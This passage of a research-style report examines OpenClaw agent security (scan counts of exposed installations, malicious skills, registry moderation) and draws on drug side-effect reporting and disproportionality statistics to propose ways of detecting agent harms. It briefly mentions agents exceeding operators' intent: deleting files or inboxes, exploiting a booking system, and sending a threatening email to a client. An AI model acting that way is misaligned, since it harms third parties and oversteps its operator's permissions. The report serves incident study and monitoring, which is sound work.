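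Companies that scan the internet find such pages by trying huge numbers of addresses and recording which ones respond. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched the results for two page titles, "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", both from the program's earlier names. This method costs little and needs no cooperation, but it would miss a fork whose author had changed the title. It also misses any copy behind a home router or a tunnel (a service that relays connections without exposing the machine). Censys noted that many operators reportedly used tunnels and that nobody had published a reliable number.

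Most of the exposed installations Censys found still required a token, a kind of password, before showing anything. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) mentions a January count of just over 900 installations that had no such protection and were leaking keys and conversation histories.

### The growing and conflicting counts

OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* reports more than 1,800 exposed installations in late January. Censys's count rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week, ending on 31 January. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, from the security-ratings company Bitsight, reports more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February, but a count over thirteen days can include installations that were online for only a few hours.

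SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February that SecurityScorecard, a rival ratings company, had found control pages at 28,663 addresses in 76 countries, and that attackers could run their own commands on 12,812 installations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gave the firm's count as 40,214 installations at 28,663 addresses, since one address can host several. A third article, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, put the firm's total above 135,000.

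The two figures that differed most were both from March and both relied on Censys. In an interview relayed by Claw Times, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks looked up the number live and read out "almost half a million", up from 230,000 a week earlier. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reported 63,070 on 31 March, counting only machines that responded to a probe and that Censys identified as running OpenClaw.

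The larger figure is about eight times the smaller. The difference probably comes from how the searches were done, because a loose search can return old records, pages that only mention the program, or the same machine under several names. The smaller figure is more credible because each machine had to pass a stated test to be counted. Still, the larger figure has entered the academic literature through *ASTELD* (2026), which gives "approximately 500,000+" for late March.

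The latest count, from October, found more than 54,000 exposed control panels. ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026) gives the figure in its summary of an Axios report based on Censys data. If Censys counted the same way both times, exposure fell by about a seventh between March and October.

### Who gains from large numbers

Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against the danger they measure. Koi's post ends with an invitation to see its product, Bitdefender's promotes a free skill checker, and Unit 42's report lists Palo Alto Networks products, including one from Koi. High numbers bring press coverage, and reporters have little reason to ask whether the same machine was counted twice.

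Findings from companies with a commercial interest can still be accurate. Koi published the name of every skill in its first count, so anyone could have checked them, and Zhao and colleagues later independently confirmed hundreds of malicious skills. Bitdefender's 17% is harder to assess without a sample size. The registry would benefit from a low number, but Koc and colleagues explicitly decline to treat their 0.3% as an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

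The non-profit Shadowserver announced daily scans for 15 kinds of software that use AI agents to break into systems in *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances*, reports that the scans found about 4,200 exposed installations. Daily scans by one organisation using the same method would be more useful for tracking OpenClaw than a series of unrelated headlines.

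### Whether operators fixed their installations

Operators had plenty of general warnings. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, published *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* on 4 February 2026. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public list where operators could look for their own machine if they knew the list existed. A list of vulnerable machines is also useful to attackers.

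CyberDesserts found that exposure had dropped sharply since a peak in February and thought that the warnings and changes by some operators had helped. That is plausible, but the same drop would occur if people had rented a server to try OpenClaw for a month and then cancelled. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether the program was still running at the same addresses behind better protection, but a scan from outside could not find a copy that its operator had properly hidden.

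Repairing the software itself is slower. Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that a later audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 more flaws. The maintainers released new versions that fixed the flaws needing action, but operators still have to install those versions themselves.

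### Registries and hosts as points of control

OpenClaw's maintainers cannot access operators' private machines, but many operators depend on services that do have an owner, such as the skill registry ClawHub. ClawHub's moderators can protect future users by removing a malicious skill, without knowing who those users are. When Zhao and colleagues checked again on 15 July, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills in their study were still identifiable in the registry, all with a warning label. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) adds that other agents, such as ZeroClaw, take skills directly from ClawHub, so removing a skill there protects some of their users too.

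Removal was sometimes slow. Zhao and colleagues' April snapshot contained 198 skills from an account that Bitdefender named in February, though the registry may already have blocked their download. Removing a skill from the registry also doesn't clean up machines that already have it. Unit 42 describes fake updaters that set up scheduled tasks, which maintained the attackers' connection even after the operator deleted the skill.

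Skills also circulate outside ClawHub. The Snyk team found malicious skills on GitHub that ClawHub had never listed, and Zhao and colleagues mention another marketplace, SkillsMP, that reports more than 2.27 million skill files. Operators can copy a skill from any of these sources or get one from a friend without ClawHub's moderators knowing.

Hosting companies can also act on exposed installations. A scanner finds only an address, but public records show which company holds it, and that company knows which customer pays for the server. It could email the customer, block the port or suspend the machine. *OpenClaw Exposure Map*, an anonymous and undated tally, lists 11,473 exposed installations at Tencent, 7,942 at DigitalOcean, 7,596 at Baidu and 3,260 at Hetzner, plus five entries under Alibaba names that total 16,033. If those figures are roughly right, these five companies could contact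 the operators of tens of thousands of installations.

The bookkeeper rents her server, so the hosting company could warn her that anyone on the internet can reach her control page. It could not do the same for a copy running on a laptop at home. The registry, the hosting company and the scanners would all miss a private fork that uses no public skills and sits behind a router.

### What scanning misses

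The scans find hostile or vulnerable software, but showing that it harmed anyone takes further evidence. Koi could list everything that Atomic Stealer takes, but not how many people lost anything. Download counts don't show this either, because attackers inflate them to make their skills look popular. The AI Incident Database's entry lists the harmed parties as "OpenClaw users", "Organizations using OpenClaw" and "Privacy", and names no specific victim.

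There is also little evidence of actual break-ins. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* cites researchers who confirmed that attackers were exploiting exposed systems, but it doesn't give the number of victims. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breach activity, which is a reason to investigate them but doesn't show that anyone got in through OpenClaw.

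Agents that behave badly on ordinary requests leave even less for a scanner to find. None of the three incidents, as reported, involved a malicious skill or an exposed control page. MJ Rathbun had an unremarkable personality file, Yue's agent apparently lost an instruction, and Bird's agent used a weakness in somebody else's booking system. The bookkeeper's invoice skill would probably pass every check on ClawHub too, because the permissions it requests, to read a ledger and send emails, match its description.

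Koc and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three scanners fully captures what a skill does when an agent runs it. They recommend running skills in isolation and recording every action, which gives the most accurate evidence but takes a lot of resources for a whole registry. These runs would still use invented tasks and an invented mailbox, so they might never produce the one combination of ledger, model and lost record that leads an agent to send a threat to the wrong client.

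Users describe some of the problems that scanners miss. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) identifies 521 instances of security weaknesses in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. The largest group, 35.3%, concerns access, including permissions so broad that the agent could do things its operator never intended.

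## Drug side effects: how many go unreported and what makes people report

Harms that a scanner can't find are discovered only if somebody notices and reports them. Drug regulators have relied on reports of side effects for about sixty years. Researchers have found that most side effects go unreported, but the reports that regulators do receive have helped take dangerous drugs off the market.

### From the patient to the WHO database

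Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide, which many women took for morning sickness, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Each doctor saw a few cases and had no national office to report them to. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark introduced the first national reporting systems later in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, and the World Health Organization (WHO) started an international monitoring programme.

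Suppose a patient develops blisters a week after starting a new medicine. Her doctor suspects the medicine and sends a report, called a "Yellow Card" in Britain, to the national centre. The patient can also send one herself. The doctor may instead tell the manufacturer, which has a legal duty to pass on serious cases. Whoever receives the report asks for missing details, looks for duplicates and considers whether the medicine is a likely cause. The national centre then shares an anonymised version with VigiBase, the WHO's worldwide database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre maintains in Sweden.

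A valid report needs only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect product. Drawing on their experience at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Ball and Dal Pan (2022) explain in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* that a company must prepare a report once it has all four. The reporter need only suspect that the product caused the reaction.

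The bookkeeper's client and the gym member in Melbourne could supply the first three, but would not know to name an AI agent as the suspect product.

Manufacturers handle much of the reporting in this system. The FDA receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public, according to Ball and Dal Pan. Many of the industry reports start with a doctor or patient contacting the company, which then writes the report and asks for any missing details. When an AI agent has no vendor, nobody has the job of writing up complaints and following up on them.

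### What a few reports can achieve

Individual case reports are the most common kind of evidence behind the safety warnings that lead to a drug's withdrawal in the European Union, according to research cited in *Improving the spontaneous reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Routledge and Bracchi, 2023). By the end of 1999, for example, the FDA had received 341 reports of disturbed heart rhythm, including 80 deaths, in people taking the heartburn drug cisapride. The manufacturer took it off the American market the following year.

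Reports can also reveal a danger in a drug that remains worth using. The clinicians Hunt and Flossman reported that interferon beta, a multiple sclerosis drug, was associated with thrombotic microangiopathy, in which clots form in the smallest blood vessels. The British regulator gave them a prize for the report in 2015, and doctors still prescribe the drug.

A reporting system can miss most cases and still detect a harm. Suppose a drug causes a rare kind of liver failure in 100 people, doctors report 6% of such cases, and three similar reports are enough to start an investigation. The national centre can expect six reports, and it has a better than nine in ten chance of getting at least three. If the drug harms only 20 people, that chance falls to about one in nine. These numbers are invented, but they show why underreporting matters most when a harm is rare or a product is new.

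The calculation also assumes that the reports name the same drug and reach the same office. Three OpenClaw operators could lose their email to the same fault and each describe it on a different website, with two operators leaving out the version, so nobody would have three similar reports.

Missing reports can do harm even when the danger eventually becomes known. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* warns that underreporting could delay the decision to withdraw a drug, and more patients would take it in the meantime.

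### Measuring what is missing

To estimate underreporting, researchers compare the number of reports with a more thorough count of the same harms. They might get that count by reading the notes of every patient on a ward, or by using prescription records to find people taking a new drug and then questioning their doctors. If this search finds 100 reactions and the national centre received reports of six, 94% went unreported.

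Another method compares rates instead of individual cases. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared two rates for a glaucoma medicine and artificial tears: spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold, and reactions per 10,000 daily doses used in a study that actively followed patients. This method needs sales figures, which OpenClaw doesn't have.

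Even the thorough count, in which staff read medical notes, misses reactions that nobody wrote down, so the true share of reactions that go unreported may be higher than the estimate. But the count may also include mild, familiar reactions, such as nausea from an antibiotic, that a regulator would learn little from.

The best-known estimate is in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Rates did not differ significantly between general practice and hospitals.

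Most serious reactions also go unreported. In five general practice studies, the median share unreported was 80% for serious or severe reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median was 95% even for serious reactions. In 19 studies that each looked for one particular serious reaction to one particular drug, the median was 85%.

The share of AI agent incidents that go unreported is unknown because no one has done the thorough count. Multiplying the known incidents by about 17, as the 94% would imply, would be unreliable because even among drug studies, the middle half of the estimates give multipliers from about 6 to 50. The unreported share for agents could well be higher than 94%, given that the three publicised OpenClaw incidents became known through people who had an audience.

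Later work shows that the reporting rate varies widely with the reaction. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. The national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years. At one Australian hospital, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. The same review gives a rate of 47.5% for 80 cases of anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction. A hospital where staff are used to reporting can evidently do far better than the median.

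*Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* found 302 serious adverse events in the records of 500 patients at a heart and lung hospital in Quebec from 2018 to 2021. None were reported to Health Canada, the regulator. The study counted any serious medical problem in a patient receiving a drug, so drugs won't have caused all 302, but it would be surprising if they had caused none.

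### Why people who notice a side effect don't report it

In 1976 the British drug-safety researcher William Inman proposed a list of reasons why doctors fail to report side effects, which became known as his "seven deadly sins". Researchers have since changed the list many times, and it no longer has seven items. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies from 36 countries, nearly all of them surveys of doctors, pharmacists and nurses, and matched the answers to an expanded version of the list. The paper is inconsistent about whether lethargy was on the original list.

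| Reason for not reporting | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents in those studies |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of what to report, or how | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lethargy, such as lack of time or forgetting | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Complacency, the belief that drugs on sale are safe | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Diffidence, the fear of looking foolish over a suspicion | 44.6% | 26.9% |
| Insecurity, the belief that nobody can be sure of the cause | 33.8% | 34.4% |
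| No form available | 33.8% | 37.4% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Indifference, the belief that one case adds nothing | 27.7% | 23.5% |
| No payment | 21.5% | 22.2% |
| No obligation to report | 18.5% | 20.9% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9.2% | 29.4% |
| Ambition to publish the case oneself | 3.1% | 15.9% |

The first column gives the percentage of studies that found each factor, not the percentage of doctors affected. Ignorance of the rules turned up in 86.2% of studies, and in those studies an average of 37.8% of respondents showed it. Feedback looks unimportant in the first column and fairly important in the second, perhaps because few surveys asked about it.

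People's stated reasons may also differ from their real ones, since "I had no time" is easier to write on a questionnaire than "I was afraid of being sued". None of the 65 studies described the people who didn't respond, who probably don't fill in side effect reports either.

Fear discourages reporting more in some settings than it does on average. In *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region*, a survey of 210 Ghanaian pharmacists, 24.8% cited legal consequences as a cause of underreporting and 24.3% cited bad publicity for their pharmacy. Only 1% thought reporting wasn't their job. The most common answer was a lack of forms, cited by about two-thirds.

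Surveys of motives also can't capture harms that people never recognised. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives* found that 38% of 132 professionals had not always reported the reactions they suspected. But among the 55 who had never sent a report, 78% said they would have reported any reaction they had noticed. These professionals either had no patients with side effects or, more likely, mistook the side effects they saw for something else, so a reward or legal duty would not have led them to report.

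### Training, easier forms and help with the paperwork

*Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 15 studies and is the strongest summary of what raises the number of reports. The table gives the total number of reports under each remedy for underreporting, as a multiple of the usual number. Brackets show the 95% confidence interval. If it includes 1, the remedy may have had no effect.

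| Remedy | Evidence | Reports compared with usual | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training session, reminder card and form | 5 randomised trials | 3.00 times (1.53 to 5.90) | Low |
| Discharge form with questions about side effects | 1 randomised trial | 2.06 times (1.11 to 3.83) | Low |
| Forms in prescription pads, or links in patient records | 2 studies over time, no control group | 1.95 times (1.33 to 2.85) | Very low |
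| Letters or emails | 2 randomised trials | 1.28 times (0.42 to 3.91) | Very low |
| Payment combined with fines, training or reminders | 2 studies over time, no control group | 4.29 times (0.32 to 56.76) | Very low |
| Payment and fines plus government regulation | 1 study over time, no control group | 1.43 times (0.54 to 3.79) | Very low |
| Pharmacist on the ward looking for side effects | 1 non-randomised comparison | 11.07 times (6.24 to 21.38) | Very low |

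Training is the best-supported way to increase reporting. In the review's illustration, 1,000 practitioners who normally send 80 reports a year would send 240 after training. Training multiplied reports of unexpected reactions by 4.72 and reports of reactions to new drugs by 8.68, and these are the reports regulators most want. But if doctors had been reporting 6% of reactions, tripling that would still leave 82% unreported. The effect also fades. Routledge and Bracchi describe one of the trials, in which reporting rose tenfold from a low base, but the effect weakened over the 13 to 16 months of follow-up.

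Making the reporting form easier to find helps, though probably less without reminders. In one hospital study, forms and reminders together raised the number of reports about fivefold in three months. The number dropped quickly when staff stopped giving spoken reminders, even though the forms were still available.

Reporting increased more when somebody else did the work. In the pharmacist study, a clinical pharmacist joined ward rounds, read the charts and interviewed patients, and recorded side effects rose from 1.4 to 15.5 per 1,000 patient-days. A Danish hospital employed a manager who completed reports from the electronic records whenever doctors asked for help, and reports rose 5.4-fold, from a base of only 2.5 a month. Neither study was randomised, but chance or enthusiasm seems unlikely to explain the elevenfold rise in the pharmacist study.

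Software can do some of the reporting. In British Columbia, clinicians record a patient's drug reactions in a program called ActionADE so that colleagues elsewhere know about them. *Developing and implementing a new health information technology innovation* explains that the province could then automatically report the serious reactions to Health Canada. Clinicians already have a reason to record reactions, because doing so protects the patient from getting the same drug again.

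The effect of feedback is harder to judge because researchers have usually tested it together with other remedies. Wales introduced a national indicator of how much general practitioners were reporting, with regular feedback, and Routledge and Bracchi link this to higher reporting over at least four years, which is longer than most of the training studies lasted.

Nearly all this research concerns professionals. The exception most relevant to agents is a study of a 2011 campaign in Scottish pharmacies that encouraged patients to send Yellow Cards. Patient reports did not increase during the six-week campaign or in the following year. In a later survey of 1,600 people in Wales, 18.4% said they knew how to report a side effect before watching a short video, and 71% said so afterwards. People who know how to report may still not do it.

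### Legal duties and payment

France has required doctors, dentists and midwives to report certain drug reactions since 1984. Between 2000 and 2009 it sent 174 reports per million inhabitants a year to the WHO's database, the 13th-highest rate among 36 high-income countries. Routledge and Bracchi know of no data showing whether the duty made a difference.

Canada is a better test because its rule is recent. Before December 2019, only industry had to report reactions, while professionals and consumers could choose whether to (Canada Gazette, *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations*, 2019). Since then, hospitals have had to report serious reactions within 30 days of documenting them. The rule stems from Vanessa's Law, named after a 15-year-old girl who died while taking cisapride, according to RAPS (2015), a society for regulatory professionals.

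The two available results can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Western Standard, a Canadian news site, relays a government evaluation in which hospitals' share of all reports rose from 1.3% to 9%. If reports from other sources stayed constant, hospitals were sending seven or eight times as many as before. Yet the Quebec researchers found that their hospital had reported none of the serious events they identified, before or after the law. Some hospitals may have responded strongly while others did nothing, and a large increase from a very low level can still leave most events unreported. In addition, the duty to report falls on the hospital, not on the doctor who sees the reaction.

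Paying people to report side effects can increase reporting. When researchers offered junior doctors about €3 per report, the number of reports rose almost 50-fold in six weeks, from a very low base, and fell substantially within six weeks of the payments ending. The doctors could also hand their reports to a colleague, so the fee may not explain the whole increase. In northern Sweden, reports rose from 39 to 62 in a year when each earned two lottery tickets, while a comparison group stayed at 50, but the numbers were too small for statistical significance. Of the professionals who answered a related survey, 78% thought paying individual reporters was improper.

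A hospital in Henan Province, China, paid staff 20 renminbi for each side-effect report and fined them 50 renminbi for each one they withheld. Reports rose 9.55-fold, but the number of serious ones did not rise. This is worrying because it suggests that staff responded by reporting easy cases. However, the result comes from a single hospital, and the effect of the bonus can't be separated from that of the fine. Sources also disagree about how much such schemes pay. Routledge and Bracchi put the payment in a similar Spanish study at 5% to 7% of a doctor's salary, while Shalviri and colleagues put it at 1%.

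None of the 15 studies in the review by Shalviri and colleagues counted false reports, so researchers have some idea how to get more reports but know almost nothing about how many of the extra ones are worthless.

### Pilots and bug hunters

Aviation regulators have tried to remove the fear of punishment. In the United States, pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who strays into restricted airspace can therefore report it to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes identifying details before adding the report to its database.

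The system gives reporters only limited protection from FAA enforcement, although *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) lists it as giving them immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation other than through the report, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or the suspension of the pilot's licence. To qualify, the pilot must have reported within ten days, not acted deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

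The arrangement suits pilots because they have a licence to lose and the FAA has a fair chance of catching them. Someone running an agent at home has no licence, and if nobody can trace the agent, a promise of leniency gives them little reason to report. What Andrew Bird's agent did at the gym might also count as a crime, which the aviation system would exclude from leniency. No single authority could fully protect him, since the police, the gym and the other member might each take action against him.

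Software companies and open-source projects have instead offered bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Bounties work well when the reporter is skilled and the project can check the claim quickly. Language models have made it easy to produce long, confidently worded reports that are false, and the people who receive them still have to read the code to find that out.

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, ended their bounty for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. Only about one in twenty of the reports they received in 2025 described a real vulnerability, and a false report that took very little effort to send could take the small team hours to handle. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. He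 did not object to AI as such, and skilled researchers using AI tools had found many genuine bugs in curl.

The same could happen to any public inbox for agent incidents, particularly one that pays for reports. OpenClaw can write and send a report as easily as an email, and an operator could set it to do so every night. Gailmard and colleagues recommend that an AI reporting system at first require reports only of severe events, and take reports of lesser harms voluntarily, because broad criteria can overwhelm the agency with poor reports. This would protect the staff, but harms such as a lost place on a waiting list or a rude email to a client would be recorded only if someone chose to report them.

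### What an operator gains and risks by reporting

Most of Inman's reasons apply to the operator of an OpenClaw agent, and several apply more strongly than they do to a doctor.

The first barrier to reporting is that people don't know how to do it. Fewer than one in five people in Wales knew how to report a side effect under a scheme that has existed since the 1960s, so it is safe to assume that very few operators have heard of the AI Incident Database. Those who have may consider a folder deleted by an agent to be a bug that doesn't belong there.

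Lethargy could easily keep the bookkeeper from reporting. A useful report would give the version of OpenClaw, the model, the installed skills and the relevant part of the log. Collecting all this might take the bookkeeper an hour, while uninstalling the program takes a minute.

Doctors can be complacent about reporting side effects because they trust that a regulator has checked the drug. Operators of open-source agents have had no such assurance, but they may also underreport, because they expect problems. Someone who installs software with no warranty, after reading a dozen warnings about it, half expects it to go wrong and may not think a failure is worth reporting. Operators can also easily become indifferent if they assume that one more lost mailbox won't surprise anyone.

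A doctor who reports a side effect also risks little embarrassment, because the drug usually gets the blame. An operator who reports harm from an agent may look bad, having given the agent its task and permissions. Summer Yue could joke about what happened to her inbox, but a bookkeeper who admits that she let an agent threaten her clients may lose them. If the cause is uncertain, she has a respectable excuse not to report it.

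Fear of legal consequences is probably the strongest deterrent to reporting when the agent has harmed someone else. The operator would be admitting the harm in writing and attaching the log as evidence. The log might also contain other people's private mail, so sending it could be a second offence. Meanwhile, a private operator usually has no clear duty to report (laws differ, and most address companies), and nobody pays operators to report or fines them for not reporting.

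Operators do have something to gain from reporting when the agent has damaged their own files and they want to keep using it, because a report to the maintainers may lead to a fix. This helps explain why people post complaints about OpenClaw on GitHub. But this incentive favours reports of harm to operators over reports of harm to strangers, and it disappears once the operator gives up on the program.

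Publicity is the other possible reward. In Inman's scheme, ambition keeps doctors from reporting because they would rather publish a case than send it to a regulator. Ambition can instead lead operators to speak up, since a good story can win them readers. Yue and Bird both told the public about their agents voluntarily. Operators get no such reward for disclosing a harm that is dull or makes them look careless.

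### No doctor between the agent and its victim

The comparison with medicine is weakest when it comes to doctors. A doctor usually knows which drug the patient took, has some training in recognising side effects, and sees enough patients to notice when two of them have the same unusual complaint. Doctors are also listed on registers, so researchers in Portugal and Spain could invite them to a training session and send them a reminder card, but nobody has a similar list of OpenClaw operators.

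Medicine accepts reports from patients, but a patient isn't quite like an agent's victim, because the patient took the drug and probably still has the packet. The bookkeeper's client and the gym member did not install anything, and the operator, who knows what happened, has good reasons to keep quiet. In medicine, the doctor often has the knowledge and comparatively little to lose, yet reporting still fails 94% of the time.

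Some people see the effects of many agents. The maintainers of programming projects receive their code, support staff at booking companies receive complaints about places that have disappeared, and hosting companies receive complaints about their customers' servers. These people could do part of what doctors do for drug side effects if they knew what signs to look for and had somewhere to send a report. The evidence on pharmacists suggests that it would be worth paying a few of these people to look for harms instead of asking everyone to remember to report them.

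Harm from an agent can be easier to trace to its cause than harm from a drug. A doctor can rarely prove that a medicine caused a particular patient's liver failure, and regulators often need many cases to be reasonably sure. An agent's log may contain the instruction it received, the step at which it went wrong and the email it sent, so a single report with a complete log could establish more than dozens of Yellow Cards. But the log belongs to the operator, who may not keep it. The operator of MJ Rathbun, for example, deleted the machines.

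## Finding a signal in reports when nobody knows the number of users

A single report with a complete log can establish what an agent did, but most reports won't include one. Someone reading those reports one at a time can't tell whether twelve complaints about deleted files are alarming or normal for a program with many users. Drug regulators handle the same problem with disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of complaints about different products and doesn't require the number of users. If a harm makes up a much larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports, someone should investigate it.

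### The two-by-two table

Suppose a public database holds 2,000 reports of harm from AI agents. Agent A accounts for 100 of them, and 12 of those describe it deleting something nobody had asked it to delete. Of the 1,900 reports about other agents, 60 describe the same problem.

| | Unrequested deletion | Any other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | a = 12 | b = 88 | 100 |
| All other agents | c = 60 | d = 1,840 | 1,900 |
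| Total | 72 | 1,928 | 2,000 |

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the common ways to reduce such a table to one number.

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Deletions make up 12% of agent A's reports and about 3.2% of everyone else's, so the PRR is 3.8.

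The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d)

Agent A has 12 deletion reports for every 88 others, and the remaining agents have 60 for every 1,840. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.2. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of proportions whenever the harm makes up a small part of all reports.

With only 12 reports, chance could have moved the ratio a good deal. To get a 95% confidence interval, analysts take the natural logarithm of the ROR, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and convert the results back. For agent A, the interval runs from about 2.2 to 8.1. Most of that width comes from the smallest cell, 12, and almost none from the 1,840. The interval accounts for chance but not for biased reporting.

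The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports, so 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many. If agent A's reports had the same mix as the whole database, 100 × 72 / 2,000 = 3.6 of them would concern deletion. Agent A has 12 deletion reports, so its IC for deletion is log₂(12 / 3.6) = 1.7.

Analysts usually add 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts first, a correction called shrinkage, which lowers agent A's IC to 1.6. *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* explains that shrinkage guards against false associations when the expected count is very low. If an obscure agent has only one report, and that report concerns deletion, the expected count is 0.036 and the observed count is 28 times as high. Shrinkage reduces that ratio to 2.8.

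None of these formulas contains the number of users. If agent A had twice as many operators with the same habits, it would have about 24 deletion reports and 176 others, and deletions would still make up 12%. Underreporting also cancels out if it affects all harms equally. The ratio is distorted only when agent A's operators differ from other people in how readily they report deletions compared with other harms.

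### How large a ratio has to be

| Measure | Common rule for flagging a pair | Agent A |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | PRR at least 2, chi-square at least 4, at least 3 reports | 3.8, 18.9 and 12 |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, at least 3 reports | 2.2 and 12 |
| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | 0.6 |

Chi-square measures how far the four counts are from what we would expect if the agent and the harm were unrelated. Agent A passes all three rules by a wide margin.

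The rules vary in practice. Cutroneo and colleagues mention a minimum of five reports as an alternative to three, and a validation study at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) flagged any pair with at least three reports and a PRR with an interval entirely above 1. *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer* leniently accepted any pair that met at least one of three rules like those in the table. According to the EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the choice of thresholds affects performance far more than the choice of ratio. It advises analysts who get too many false alarms to raise the minimum number of reports before raising the minimum ratio, because a drug that raises a risk only moderately may never produce a high ratio.

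False alarms are unavoidable when a computer checks every pair of agent and harm. Twenty agents and fifty kinds of harm make 1,000 pairs, and even if no agent had any special fault, chance alone could put as many as about 25 pairs over the ROR threshold. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug safety studies, most of which did not adequately address this problem.

For this reason, specialists call a pair that passes the thresholds a "signal of disproportionate reporting". It becomes a full signal only after someone has read the reports and found a new, plausible link worth investigating. For agent A, that person would check whether the 12 reports describe the same sort of deletion and whether they involve the same version or skill. An investigator could then install the same software and try to reproduce the deletion, which is much easier than reproducing a side effect in a patient.

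Statistical screening has worked well for regulators who follow up on the signals it produces. PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring* reports an EMA study in which screening could have detected about 54% of the important side effects earlier than routine monitoring did. Published analyses have a worse record. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* concludes that the vast majority of signals found this way were never verified, so nobody knows whether to take them seriously. An agent database that published ratios without paying anyone to read the reports would probably produce more unverified signals.

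### When a story goes viral

Now suppose an operator posts a video about agent A deleting her photographs, and millions of people watch it. Twenty other operators of agent A, who had lost files and told nobody, then send in reports. Agent A now has 120 reports, 32 of them about deletion, and its PRR has risen from 3.8 to 8.4 even though its software deletes no more files than before.

This is stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity rather than more harm. All 20 reports may be true, but the comparison is unfair because nobody prompted the operators of other agents to report their lost files. The extra reports also make agent A's other faults look less common. If 10 of its original 100 reports concerned unwanted emails, their share falls from 10% to 8.3% even though nothing about the emails has changed.

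General publicity about an agent distorts the PRR less than publicity about a specific harm. If a news story called agent A dangerous without naming a harm, reports of every kind about it might double, but the PRR would stay at 3.8. The EMA guideline notes this advantage of ratios over raw counts.

A change of antidepressant in New Zealand shows how much publicity can increase reports. In 2017 the government's medicines agency moved 45,000 patients on venlafaxine to a different generic brand, which it described as pharmaceutically identical. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) counted about 6 side effect reports a month before any publicity and about 79 a month during the four months when the main television news ran stories about patients who felt worse. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts mentioned,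 rose from 0.4 a month to 24. Newspaper articles earlier that year had a much smaller effect.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect feel it, or blame the drug for symptoms they would have had anyway. That may be right, but patients belatedly reporting older problems could produce the same rise in report counts. Only the mistaken blame applies to agents, since expecting to lose a file doesn't make an operator lose it. Someone who can't find an email the day after watching the video may well blame the agent.

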